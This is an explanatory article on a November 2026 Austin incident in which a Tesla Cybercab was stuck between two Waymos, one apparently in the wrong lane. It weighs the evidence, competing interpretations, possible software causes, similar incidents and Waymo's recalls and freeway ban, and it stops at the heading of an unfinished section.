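# The November 2026 robotaxi standoff in Austin: a Tesla Cybercab caught between two Waymos

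## What happened in Austin and how it is known

In early November 2026, a Tesla Cybercab carrying a passenger stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, between two Waymo cars, one facing it and one behind it. All three were robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human driver in the car. The passenger, Chase Dowling, posted photographs on the social network X and wrote that the Waymo facing him had turned right into the wrong lane. The public record consists of his posts and one trade press article, which mentions no collision or injury.

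Tesla has run robotaxis since 2025, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has run them for longer. Their cars used to encounter mostly human drivers but now also encounter each other. About a week before Dowling's posts, *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) described a video of a standoff between a Waymo, a Cybercab and a third company's car.

### Dowling's account

Alvarez (2026) reported the incident on 4 November in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, an article on EVwire, a news site about electric vehicles. According to the article, Dowling posted the first photo on Tuesday 3 November and called the scene a "Robotaxi standoff". A standoff here means that each vehicle waits for another to move, so none does; engineers call this a deadlock. Dowling took the photo from inside the Cybercab. It shows a Waymo Jaguar I-PACE stopped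 head-on in front of him and the Cybercab's screen, which still read "Arriving soon".

Another user asked whether the Waymo was going the wrong way. Dowling answered that it had turned right at the light and gone "directly into the wrong lane". The second Waymo, which he called its "compatriot", was arriving behind him at the same time. He later shared a second photo, taken at street level, showing the Cybercab between the two Waymos.

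X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number. The ID numbers in the links that Alvarez gives decode to about 2:27 p.m. Austin time for the first photo and 2:36 p.m. for the street-level one. Dowling could have uploaded either picture after the cars had moved on, so the nine minutes between the posts can't be taken as a minimum for how long the cars stood there. The date is also that of the posts, though the standoff very probably happened the same day.

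The street-level photo shows the Cybercab between two other cars, so it was almost certainly taken from outside the Cybercab. Either Dowling got out or somebody else took it. Alvarez credits the image to Dowling without further explanation. If he did get out, that may have been a second reason the Cybercab wasn't moving by then, because according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), the car should stop driving itself and park when a passenger's seat belt comes undone or a door stays open.

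During a ride, the Cybercab's touchscreen shows trip progress and an estimated time of arrival, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), so "Arriving soon" was probably the ordinary message for a trip near its end. It does not show whether the driving system had registered the obstacle.

### The geometry of the turn

Traffic in the United States keeps to the right, so a car turning right at a junction should stay close to the near corner and finish with the centre line between it and oncoming traffic. To finish nose to nose with an oncoming car in its proper lane, the Waymo would have had to make a wrong-lane turn, meaning one that ends in a lane meant for oncoming traffic. It would have had to swing wide, cross the centre line and stop in the lane that leads up to the traffic light.

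The Cybercab was presumably driving towards the light on the street that the first Waymo entered. The second Waymo came up behind the Cybercab, so it was presumably travelling the same way, in a lane where it was allowed to be. On this reconstruction, only the first Waymo made a driving error, and the second added to the problem only by occupying the space into which the Cybercab might have reversed.

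All of that is inferred from one sentence by Dowling, which mentions a right turn, a light, a wrong lane and a car behind. It doesn't give the Cybercab's direction of travel, the number of lanes or whether the street was two-way. "Wrong lane" fits a two-way street better, since on a one-way street the Waymo would have been driving against traffic in any lane, but people use such phrases loosely. Roadworks or a stopped delivery van could have forced the Waymo over the line, or the Cybercab could have been over it instead.

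The photos, as Alvarez describes them, establish that the cars stood still and which way they faced, but they cannot show the path of a turn. The evidence for the turn is Dowling's account. He was in a good position to see it, sitting in a two-seater with the Waymo directly ahead, and he had given his explanation by the time the article came out, about thirteen hours after his first post.

### What the record leaves out

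Alvarez does not name the street or junction, or say how long the standoff lasted. Alvarez also does not explain how it ended, so it is unclear whether a car reversed, one squeezed past or a person came to move one. Alvarez does not say whether either Waymo had passengers, and does not mention remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer a car's questions or suggest a path while the car does the driving. The article includes no statement from Tesla, Waymo or the police, and the only source it lists is Dowling on X.

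Official records probably won't fill these gaps. City staff keep a public log of incidents with driverless cars, compiled from other city departments and calls to the 3-1-1 service line. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, nobody validates the entries, and the log excludes reports made only on social media. The standoff will therefore not be in it unless somebody also told the city. Companies must send collision data to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, but nothing in Dowling's account suggests that the cars touched.

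Tesla and Waymo probably have better evidence. Texas requires every commercial driverless vehicle to carry a recording device that allows retrieval of information after "a collision or traffic incident", according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles handout *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). It is unclear whether three stationary cars count as a traffic incident, but each company may still hold data that would establish where the cars were and how they got there.

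The evidence consists of one witness's account, two photographs and one outlet's report. EVwire advertises deals on electric cars and calls its readers "EV geeks", and Alvarez finds the standoff funny, cites Waymo's own safety figures and concludes that robotaxis are worth supporting. That bias would more likely lead the outlet to play down a robotaxi's mistake than to invent one. It doesn't obviously favour Tesla over Waymo either, since both run electric cars. EVwire presents the wrong lane as fact in its headline but says in the summary that the Waymo "reportedly" turned into it, which is more accurate. Dowling was a customer of one company describing a mistake by its rival, so he may have been biased, though his quoted words read more like amusement than complaint. It is hard to doubt that a Cybercab and a Waymo stopped face to face in Austin, and the wrong-lane turn is likely, though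 only one person's account supports it.

### The cars and the terms

An automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving in a robotaxi. Texas law defines the system in nearly the same way. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes it as one that can perform "the entire dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. The law takes its levels of automation from a standard by SAE International, an engineering body, whose scale runs up to Level 5. At Level 2, a human driver has to supervise throughout. A Level 4 system drives without human help, but only in set areas and conditions, and Level 5 would remove that restriction. The state counts a vehicle as automated only if it can operate at Level 4 or 5. It holds such vehicles to the same traffic laws as any other, so a Waymo that turns into the oncoming lane breaks whatever rule a human driver would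 break by doing so.

The Waymo in Dowling's first photo was a Jaguar I-PACE, an electric car designed for human drivers, with a steering wheel and pedals. Waymo fits the car with its own sensors and computers. The company was already testing the model in and around downtown Austin when it announced its plans for the city (Waymo, 2023).

The Cybercab is a gold-coloured two-seater that Tesla designed to operate without a driver and classes as Level 4. It has cameras on its front fenders and no side mirrors. It also has no steering wheel, accelerator pedal or brake pedal. The regulator NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) uses slightly narrower wording, describing the cars as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls".

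The qualification is somewhat relevant because the car can be moved manually. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes a touchscreen control that two riders found but could not operate. It is for emergency crews, who have to ask Tesla's support staff to unlock it. In its rescue sheet for the car, Tesla restricts the control to uniformed responders who need to move the vehicle briefly to a safer place.

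An ordinary passenger has fewer options. Touching Pull Over on the screen requests a stop at the side of the road as soon as it is safe, and touching Support calls Tesla's staff. A physical Stop button between the ceiling lights requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to the same staff. None of these would let a passenger back a Cybercab away from a Waymo. Dowling could ask for help, wait, or get out and walk. Alvarez does not mention which Dowling did.

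### Robotaxi services in Austin

Of the companies now operating in Austin, Waymo was the first to offer rides to the public. The Austin Chronicle reported that people could opt in to its cars through the Uber app from March 2025. Tesla followed on Sunday 22 June 2025 (Hetzner, 2025, *Tesla robotaxi finally launches but hiccups include long wait times*). It started with between 10 and 20 Model Ys, its ordinary family car, according to Saleem in *Watch As A Tesla Robotaxi Repeatedly Tries To Swerve*. At first, a safety driver rode in the passenger seat. A month after the launch, Waymo had more than 100 cars operating in the city and Tesla had about 20, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin City Council presented with update on driverless cars*.

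Zoox, which Amazon owns, came third. It had tested in Austin since 2024 and opened its service first to employees and then to people on a waiting list, as Fox 7 Austin's *'Zoox' self-driving cars to roll out in Austin* described. Its vehicle can drive in either direction and has four seats that face inwards. Like the Cybercab, it has no steering wheel or pedals, Axios Austin noted. NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption from federal rules for its paid service, Fortune (2026) reported, whereas Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable federal safety standards. On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the first few Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the company had reached that conclusion.

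Tesla was the second company to launch a robotaxi service in Austin, and Zoox was the third. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, places Tesla third, after Waymo in March 2025 and Zoox in March 2026, because it dates Tesla's entry to the Cybercab's public opening on 4 September 2026. The Cybercab was a new vehicle in a Tesla service that had already been carrying passengers for more than fourteen months. The city now lists all three companies as deployed, two more as testing and one as mapping the streets. The city cannot regulate any of them because Texas reserves that power to the state.

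Fleet sizes in Austin are harder to determine, since the official register covers all of Texas and does not record where a car operates. When the register opened to the public on 28 May 2026, it listed 577 vehicles for Waymo, 42 for Tesla and 35 for Zoox, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) noted that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised 500 robotaxis in Austin alone by the end of 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*, which keeps a copy of the state record, listed 736 Waymo vehicles on 1 September.

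Both fleets then grew very fast. By 17 November Tesla had 1,507 registered vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, including 874 I-PACEs, according to the Chinese site IT之家 in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Tesla first passed Waymo on 10 November, so Waymo still had the larger fleet in the state when Dowling took his ride. The number of registered Cybercabs stayed at 573 from late October until 17 November. It had reached 1,107 by the end of the month, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026).

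Only rough figures are available for Austin. Tesla announced in October that more than 300 Cybercabs were serving the city, according to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026). In mid-November Austin was still the only place where the public could ride in one, so the number at work there on 3 November was probably between 300 and the 573 on the register, though a registered car need not be in service. For Waymo, 快科技 gives about 250 cars over 140 square miles. It names no source, and the figure may well have been out of date because Waymo was adding cars quickly in Texas. Even so, the city had hundreds of Cybercabs and probably hundreds of Waymos, so they must have been meeting at junctions all day.

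## Four readings of the incident

Alvarez interpreted the standoff in two sentences, and Dowling, as quoted, only described it. The other readings come from people discussing robotaxis in general or other incidents, mostly before November. Some of their comments fit Dowling's ride better than others.

### An awkward moment in a young service

Alvarez wrote that robotaxis are still in "their early days", so a few awkward moments are normal. Alvarez also weighed the standoff against Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. On this view, passengers occasionally lose some time, but fewer people end up in hospital. Anyone who accepts both points should want more robotaxis, even if they sometimes cause jams.

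Waymo makes the same argument about its service as a whole, and gives a reason to think the awkward moments will become less common. When a human driver learns from a bad turn, only that driver improves, but Waymo told CNN (2026), for a June investigation of its cars' mistakes, that it applies such lessons to its entire fleet. An "edge case" is the industry's term for a situation that nobody trained the cars to handle. In The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times report from August 2026, Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp said the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded. Franklin Trujillo, who leads its expansion into new cities, said the goal was to handle them "regardless if we've seen them before".

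Numbers in the same report partly support them. Waymo had grown from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000, and was selling about 500,000 trips a week. It had issued three recalls since December, as many as in the previous 22 months. (A recall is a safety correction filed with NHTSA, and for robotaxis it usually means a software update.) Recalls came a little under three times as often, from a fleet more than five times as large, so there were fewer per car. But this is weak evidence of better driving, because a software flaw is in every car at once, and a bigger fleet mostly means that somebody finds it sooner.

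Freeways have been a harder test of the claim that the fleet learns. In May a Waymo carrying a couple near San Francisco swerved through traffic cones and sped up in a closed lane. Waymo recalled the software, took its cars off freeways and put them back in late July. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but within days three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had coned off. California then banned the company from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide, including in Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). One recurring fault doesn't refute the general claim, but a software update can evidently leave the same fault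 in every car that receives it.

"Early days" may also be the wrong excuse for this particular mistake. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on driverless car policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Times, referring to marathons and festivals, that some situations are unusual for driverless cars but "not necessarily edge cases for transportation". His point applies even more strongly to a right turn at a traffic light, which is a routine part of driving. The excuse is stronger if roadworks or a parked van forced the Waymo over the line.

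### A pattern that other people pay for

CNN examined about 1,200 incidents, using public records such as calls for service, police reports and council meetings. It found hundreds in which Waymos had trouble with everyday situations. In one video from Austin, a Waymo appeared to cross double yellow lines and drive on the wrong side of the road. In Phoenix, a Waymo drove onto light rail tracks with a passenger inside. The written version of the investigation also covered cars that failed to yield to pedestrians or drove into floodwater, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026).

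People who hold this reading care more about who has to deal with the mistakes than about the mistakes themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll of San Francisco's emergency management department told CNN that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. San Francisco officials said that police officers often have to attend to stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff also ask for welfare checks on passengers who don't get out, some of whom turn out to be drunk and asleep. After the city's fireworks on 4 July, Waymos blocked junctions, and some drivers sat behind them for more than three hours. Several of the Waymos ran out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. Motor1 reported on a driver stuck for 50 minutes behind two Waymos. Someone who replied to her video said that when they called the police about another stalled Waymo, the dispatcher "sighed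 heavily" at the name.

Officials in Austin make the same complaint. Lieutenant William White, who heads highway enforcement for the city's police, said in WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* that the technology "was deployed too quickly in too vast amounts". He said the cars freeze and often don't respond to officers' hand signals, though Waymo had told first responders they would. Police also reported that cars drove around barricades into closed construction zones, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. A fire official described a Waymo that backed over a hose line in October 2025 and got stuck when the hose filled with water, according to The Austin Chronicle. By November 2025, the school district had counted 19 times that Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses.

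In the best-known case, from March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. "This is why we should not have self-driving cars," an onlooker said in a video that The Texas Tribune (2026) described. The emergency services, however, said that the problem was over quickly and had no significant effect on patients (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

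Jonathan Morrison, the administrator of the federal regulator NHTSA, wrote in July of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are edge cases. One of two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November also supports White's point about hand signals. It concerned, in the company's words, "intersections with manual traffic control", which presumably means junctions where a person directs the traffic.

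The size of the pattern is unclear. Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its rides. That must be right, because even if all 1,200 had happened in a single week, they would have been about one ride in 400, and they were surely spread over much longer. But CNN pointed out that federal and state rules don't require Waymo to track near misses fully, so its count includes only what somebody reported.

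A comparison with human drivers is also missing. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*, which also covered the now-defunct robotaxi company Cruise, found no comparable statistics for human drivers. Two emergency doctors told its author that people fairly often get in the way of ambulances, but the author still guessed that driverless cars were the bigger nuisance.

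None of these officials was talking about Dowling's ride. As in their cases, a car apparently broke a basic rule and then blocked the road. But the only person known to have been inconvenienced was a passenger in another robotaxi, and no police officer or firefighter is reported to have resolved the standoff.

### Fleets that cannot negotiate

The earlier standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab happened on a narrow Austin street. Herger, who blogs about driverless cars, argued that companies had trained their systems to cope with erratic human drivers, but that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. Herger had already seen "duels" between two robotaxis.

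快科技 went further and called the problem structural rather than a simple malfunction. Two people who meet on a narrow street can settle who goes first with a glance or a wave, but a robotaxi decides from its own sensors and software and cannot tell another company's car that it is about to reverse. 快科技 concluded that such scenes may become more frequent as the three fleets in Austin grow.

Simple arithmetic supports that conclusion. If two fleets both double and keep to the same streets, meetings between them roughly quadruple, because twice as many cars from one company each meet twice as many from the other. Unless the cars get better at resolving those meetings, standoffs between them should grow faster than the fleets. Tesla nearly doubled its registered Cybercabs in Texas in the second half of November.

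Cars from a single company also get stuck, which weakens this reading. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* described three Waymos in an apparent standoff on a dead-end street in San Francisco, which ended only when an employee arrived. Those cars had one operator, so rivalry between companies can't have kept them there.

Both articles appeared before Dowling's posts, and his case supports them only in part. A Cybercab and a Waymo did face each other, and the one person known to be present had no steering wheel. But two of the three cars belonged to Waymo, which could in principle have moved either of them without any agreement with Tesla. The missing channel between the companies could at most explain why the cars stayed where they were, not why the first Waymo was in the wrong lane.

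### One company's driving against its rival's

Some Tesla enthusiasts see such encounters as evidence that Tesla's cars drive better. In February a Tesla influencer posted a video from Austin and credited a Tesla robotaxi with spotting an oncoming Waymo early and avoiding it (Shaikh, 2026, *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths*). They could argue that in November a Waymo again crossed onto the Tesla's side of the road and the Tesla again did nothing wrong. They could also cite a Waymo that drove against traffic on an Austin frontage road in December 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025).

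Dowling didn't make this argument in the words Alvarez quotes. He blamed the Waymo for the turn but didn't say his own car drove better. Alvarez didn't say so either, and used Waymo's crash figures to defend robotaxis of every make. This is generous to Tesla because the figures cover only Waymo's cars.

A Waymo supporter could assemble a similar list about Tesla. On the day Tesla's service opened in Austin in June 2025, when it was still tiny, one of its cars hesitated at a junction and entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic, according to Fortune (2025). TechRadar covered a later incident under the headline *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*. BASENOR's *Cybercab Stops Mid-Road in New Incident Video* described an incident that a Tesla enthusiast shared on 5 September 2026, the day after the Cybercab opened to the public. A Cybercab had stopped in the middle of a road,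 and the enthusiast argued that it should have pulled over.

Lists like these can't show which company drives better. Waymo has operated in Austin for longer and had far more cars there for most of that time, so it has had more chances to be filmed making mistakes. The people filming aren't a neutral sample either, since Tesla's fans ride in Teslas and film what they see through the windscreen. Some of them also publish the Teslas' mistakes, though. The man who recorded the wrong-lane entry in 2025 was a Tesla investor. A fair comparison would need each company's rate of such errors per mile on similar streets.

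The case for Tesla on 3 November is weak even if Dowling was right about everything. His Cybercab stopped in front of an obstacle while another car was behind it, as almost any human or automated driver would have done.

### Where the readings are compatible

A robotaxi service can injure few people and still block streets. The Jalopnik article that described Waymo's three stuck cars also called its fleet safer than human drivers. In its reply to CNN, Waymo didn't deny the incidents. It acknowledged that no technology is perfect and claimed 13 times fewer serious-injury crashes. According to Maxwell, Bryant Walker Smith, who researches autonomous vehicles, told CNN that robotaxis replace one set of transport problems with another. Alvarez could agree and still argue that the new problems are preferable to the old ones.

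Waymo and the city officials may also be counting different things. Karp spoke of a rate, while police dispatchers deal with the total number of incidents. With nearly 4,000 cars on the road instead of 700, each car would have to cause over 80% fewer incidents to keep that total from rising. Waymo's cars could therefore be improving even though the police keep getting calls.

The argument about communication is compatible with either view, because it concerns a different part of the event. Bad driving could explain why one car entered the wrong lane, while the lack of any way to negotiate could explain why several cars then failed to resolve the standoff.

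The readings still conflict on some points, including whether such standoffs will become more common. Anyone who thinks Waymo simply drives worse than Tesla will expect fewer of them as Tesla's share of traffic grows. Herger and 快科技 give reasons to expect more, because even well-driven cars from different companies would have no way to coordinate which one reverses.

### Where they part

Four questions of fact separate the readings.

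If a Waymo turns into the wrong lane only once in many millions of miles, Alvarez's shrug is reasonable. If Waymos do it every week in Austin, the people who see a pattern of rule-breaking have the better case. The Tesla enthusiasts would have to show that Waymos make such turns more often per mile than Teslas do.

A standoff like this may come from caution rather than missing communication. A message from the Cybercab asking the Waymo to back up would have helped only if the Waymo's software allowed it to reverse towards a junction. Waymo told CNN that its cars default to the safest option when they are unsure, which can mean stopping. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymos held up by a van in San Francisco because they wouldn't cross a double solid line to pass it. No competitor's robotaxi was involved, and a radio link between robotaxis would not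 have cleared the obstruction.

The next question is how fast people can clear a standoff, and who is affected until they do. Waymo told CNN it has 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time, and that a car may reject the manoeuvre they suggest. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Times that the cars often fail to detect that they are in trouble, so they don't request help. If Waymo's staff usually free a car within a minute or two, a standoff is a small nuisance to its passengers. It is harder to excuse if other drivers wait for an hour or a police officer has to come.

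Finally, crash rates do not measure the harm in complaints about blocked cars. Alvarez answered one such story with a statistic about serious injuries. No car is known to have touched another in Dowling's standoff, so neither it nor many more like it would change that statistic, however long they lasted. The figure still matters to anyone deciding whether robotaxis are worth having at all, because a serious injury is far worse than a long wait. It is much less useful to a city that has already accepted them and wants its streets clear.

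## How driverless cars end up in the wrong lane, and how often

No published source explains the Waymo's turn in Austin. A right turn at a traffic light takes several steps, and an error at almost any of them could leave a car facing oncoming traffic.

### How the software makes a right turn

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and the company maps streets in detail before it offers rides on them. Tesla relies on cameras that feed a neural network, as Saleem noted, and says it doesn't need such detailed maps. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that a single network turns camera images, navigation data and the car's own motion directly into steering and acceleration. In December 2025, Waymo described a system with more separate parts. One large model interprets the sensor data, predicts what other road users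 will do and proposes a path, which a separate layer checks before the car follows it. A failure is harder to trace to a particular step in Tesla's design, but both companies' cars have to solve the same problems.

A driverless car could end up in the wrong lane if it misjudged its own position. Satellite positioning can be several metres out among tall buildings, and a city lane is only about three metres wide, so satellites alone could put a car a full lane off. Waymo's cars therefore match kerbs, poles and other features their sensors detect against a stored map, which normally fixes their position to within centimetres. If the match failed, the software would place every lane wrongly, and a car aiming for the middle of its own lane might drive down the middle of the next one. This is an unlikely cause of a single bad turn, because a car that was a lane out would probably have been driving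 badly before it reached the light.

The software also has to work out which lanes exist on the street ahead and which way traffic runs in each. A detailed map holds this information, which helps when the markings are hard to see. But the map is wrong if nobody has updated it since a city made a one-way street two-way or a road crew shifted the lanes. The sensors may still pick up the change, so an outdated map causes a wrong turn only if the software misses the evidence or gives the map more weight. A car without such a map has to infer the direction of each lane from paint, signs and other vehicles, and worn paint, low sun or a lorry parked over the centre line can remove the most important clue. On an empty street with no visible centre line, two lanes in opposite directions look much like two lanes in the same direction.

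While it waits to turn, the car predicts what everyone nearby will do, for example whether a pedestrian will step onto the crossing or an oncoming car will turn left into the same street. A bad prediction alone rarely sends a car into an oncoming lane, but it can make that lane look available. Suppose a van has stopped just past the corner. The car should wait if the van is about to pull away, but driving around it makes sense if it will be there all afternoon. A mistake about oncoming traffic is worse, because a car that starts around the van while the far lane is empty will get stuck if another car arrives before it can pull back in.

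Next, the software picks a lane to finish in and a curve that leads there. For a right turn, the target is normally the lane nearest the kerb. If a bus or a row of cones blocks that lane, the car may be able to use the next one to the left, but on a street with one lane each way, that lane carries oncoming traffic. Even if the software picks the correct lane, the car can miss it by steering too late or by swinging wide to keep clear of a pedestrian.

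Planning software commonly compares many possible curves and penalises each for faults such as passing close to a cyclist, braking hard, crossing a solid line or making no progress. The car follows the curve with the lowest total penalty. Engineers used to set these penalties by hand, whereas newer systems learn much of the trade-off from examples of driving. Either way, crossing the centre line has to carry a high penalty without being forbidden, because a car that never crossed it would get stuck behind a broken-down lorry. Elluswamy gave a similar example of a Tesla choosing between driving through a large puddle and going around it in the oncoming lane. He argued that going around is better if the car can see that nobody is coming. A robotaxi on the wrong side of the road may therefore have identified the lane correctly and chosen it because the other options had higher penalties.

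Waymo has acknowledged both kinds of error, though only on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said its cars had entered roadworks partly because the software failed to recognise them and partly because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In a turn, the software could likewise mistake the oncoming lane for an ordinary one, or recognise it but give priority to avoiding some other danger.

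The software repeats this process many times a second, so a brief error usually corrects itself before the car has moved far. A car that ends up stopped in an oncoming lane has probably either made the same mistake throughout the turn or detected it too late to do anything except brake. Dowling's photos are consistent with either explanation. The Waymo stopped in front of the Cybercab, so it had presumably detected the other car, but it would also have stopped for an obstacle in its own lane. The photos therefore can't show whether its software had registered that it was on the wrong side. Without Waymo's recorded data, the cause in Austin will probably stay unknown.

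### Other robotaxis in oncoming lanes

The closest match in Austin is a video that a Tesla influencer, who posts as TslaChan, shared on Monday 9 February 2026. Shaikh described a Waymo that turns onto the road and then appears to cross the yellow lines in the middle. TslaChan, whose Tesla avoided the Waymo, wrote that it had entered the road at "a steeper angle than expected". Waymo had not answered a request for comment when the article came out. The description fits a car that aimed for the correct lane but turned too wide. Such an error lasts a second or two on a clear road, but if another car is already waiting there, the two can end up nose to nose.

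A case in Arizona sounds even more like Dowling's. In *Austin Rider Says Waymo Wouldn’t Stop Veering Into Oncoming Traffic*, Samuels mentions a Waymo that turned into opposing traffic near Arizona State University after a light changed. She includes no date and no explanation from the company.

Her article, which Motor1 published on 22 February 2026, is mainly about Tyler Crawford, who filmed himself in a Waymo in Austin that appeared to be driving towards oncoming traffic. Crawford wrote that the car had first turned into roadworks and then headed towards oncoming vehicles. If he was right about the order of events, the most likely explanation is that the roadworks had changed the lanes and the software failed to follow the new layout. Motor1 had asked Waymo for comment but had not received any.

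The Waymo on the frontage road in December 2025 probably made a different mistake. Frontage roads run alongside freeways, and in Texas cities they are usually one-way. A car driving against that traffic has entered the road the wrong way, so no lane would have been correct. This could result from a missed sign or a map error, but not from a badly drawn curve. Samuels reports that other drivers had to slow down or stop as the Waymo went by. Her article includes only a general response from Waymo, which said it is "committed to improving road safety" and takes such situations seriously.

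In Inglewood, near Los Angeles, a driver named Kimoon Kim filmed a Waymo on the wrong side of the road during heavy World Cup traffic. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane* (2026) reported the video on 22 June 2026 and placed it near Century and Crenshaw boulevards. The footage shows the Waymo stopped to the left of a double yellow line. According to Kim, who feared a serious crash, it then cut him off as it merged back into the correct lane. ABC7 included no comment from Waymo. The software may have mistaken a queue of traffic for parked cars and gone around it, which would be an error of prediction. It is still odd that the car crossed the line, because the 23 Waymos that waited behind a van in San Francisco did so to avoid crossing a double solid line.

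Tesla's system made a similar error on its first day in Austin, 22 June 2025. The podcaster Rob Maurer uploaded a video of his whole trip, and a 12-second clip from it spread on social media. Saleem wrote that the car repeatedly tried to swerve into the wrong lane, whereas Fortune reported that it entered one. Saleem guessed that either Tesla's remote staff or the software corrected the car, but gave no evidence. The safety driver in the passenger seat could also have stopped it. The article contains no statement from Tesla. The clip shows that Waymo's cars are not the only ones that make this error, but it reveals little about a Cybercab running software from more than a year later.

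None of these articles includes a technical explanation from the company involved, so the causes suggested here are guesses based on videos or passengers' descriptions. If the guesses are even roughly right, the cases have more than one cause. An update that improved the path a car takes through a turn wouldn't help a car that had misread roadworks, so such videos may keep appearing even as Waymo fixes individual problems.

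### What regulators have acted on

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo in May 2024 after 22 reports about its cars, according to Krisher (2024), in *Waymo self-driving cars probed by government over crashes*. Seventeen were crashes with objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles, and five were possible traffic violations. No injuries were reported. Some incidents happened shortly after a car behaved unexpectedly near traffic control devices, which include signs, signals and cones. NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025, after Waymo recalled its software over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The inquiry is of little use for estimating how Waymo's cars drive now, because the company has changed its software many times since May 2024. Waymo was giving just over 50,000 rides a week at that time, about a tenth of its number in August 2026.

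The June 2026 recall covered all 3,871 Waymos that could then drive on freeways without a human driver. In its filing, Waymo listed six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. It restricted freeway driving and made some changes to how it handled closures, but on 18 May seven more Waymos drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall three weeks later. The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in a work zone. Every affected car had it by 29 June.

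It did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. These incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to ban Waymo's cars from state freeways. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working.

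The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". To get the ban lifted, Waymo must prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable.

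Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that one was for closed freeway lanes and that the company was still working on a remedy. For now, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways. The other recall, about hand signals at junctions, followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer until something apparently blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

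Each November recall appears to cover Waymo's entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the recall documents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a press report that gave 3,871 instead. That number probably came from the June filing, which has the same figure.

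Driving into a closed freeway lane is a different fault from turning into the wrong lane. The closed lane normally carries traffic in the car's own direction, and a car that enters it has missed or overridden temporary cones and signs. The road crew are the people most at risk. A wrong-lane turn breaks a permanent rule, and the main danger is a head-on collision. Freeways have no right turns at traffic lights, and a barrier or a strip of ground usually separates the two directions. Waymo kept driving on ordinary streets after the freeway ban, so an earlier ban wouldn't have kept its car away from Dowling's.

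The two faults could still overlap on city streets, because software that is poor at interpreting cones on a freeway may also be poor at it where cones have moved the centre line, as may have happened to Crawford. The recalls are therefore weak evidence about wrong-lane turns in roadworks, and hardly any evidence about turns on a clear street. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA's other open questions about Waymo concern stopped school buses and a child whom one of the company's cars struck in January. Wrong-lane turns are not on that list, but they may not be rare, since most end without a collision for the company to report.

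### Working out a rate

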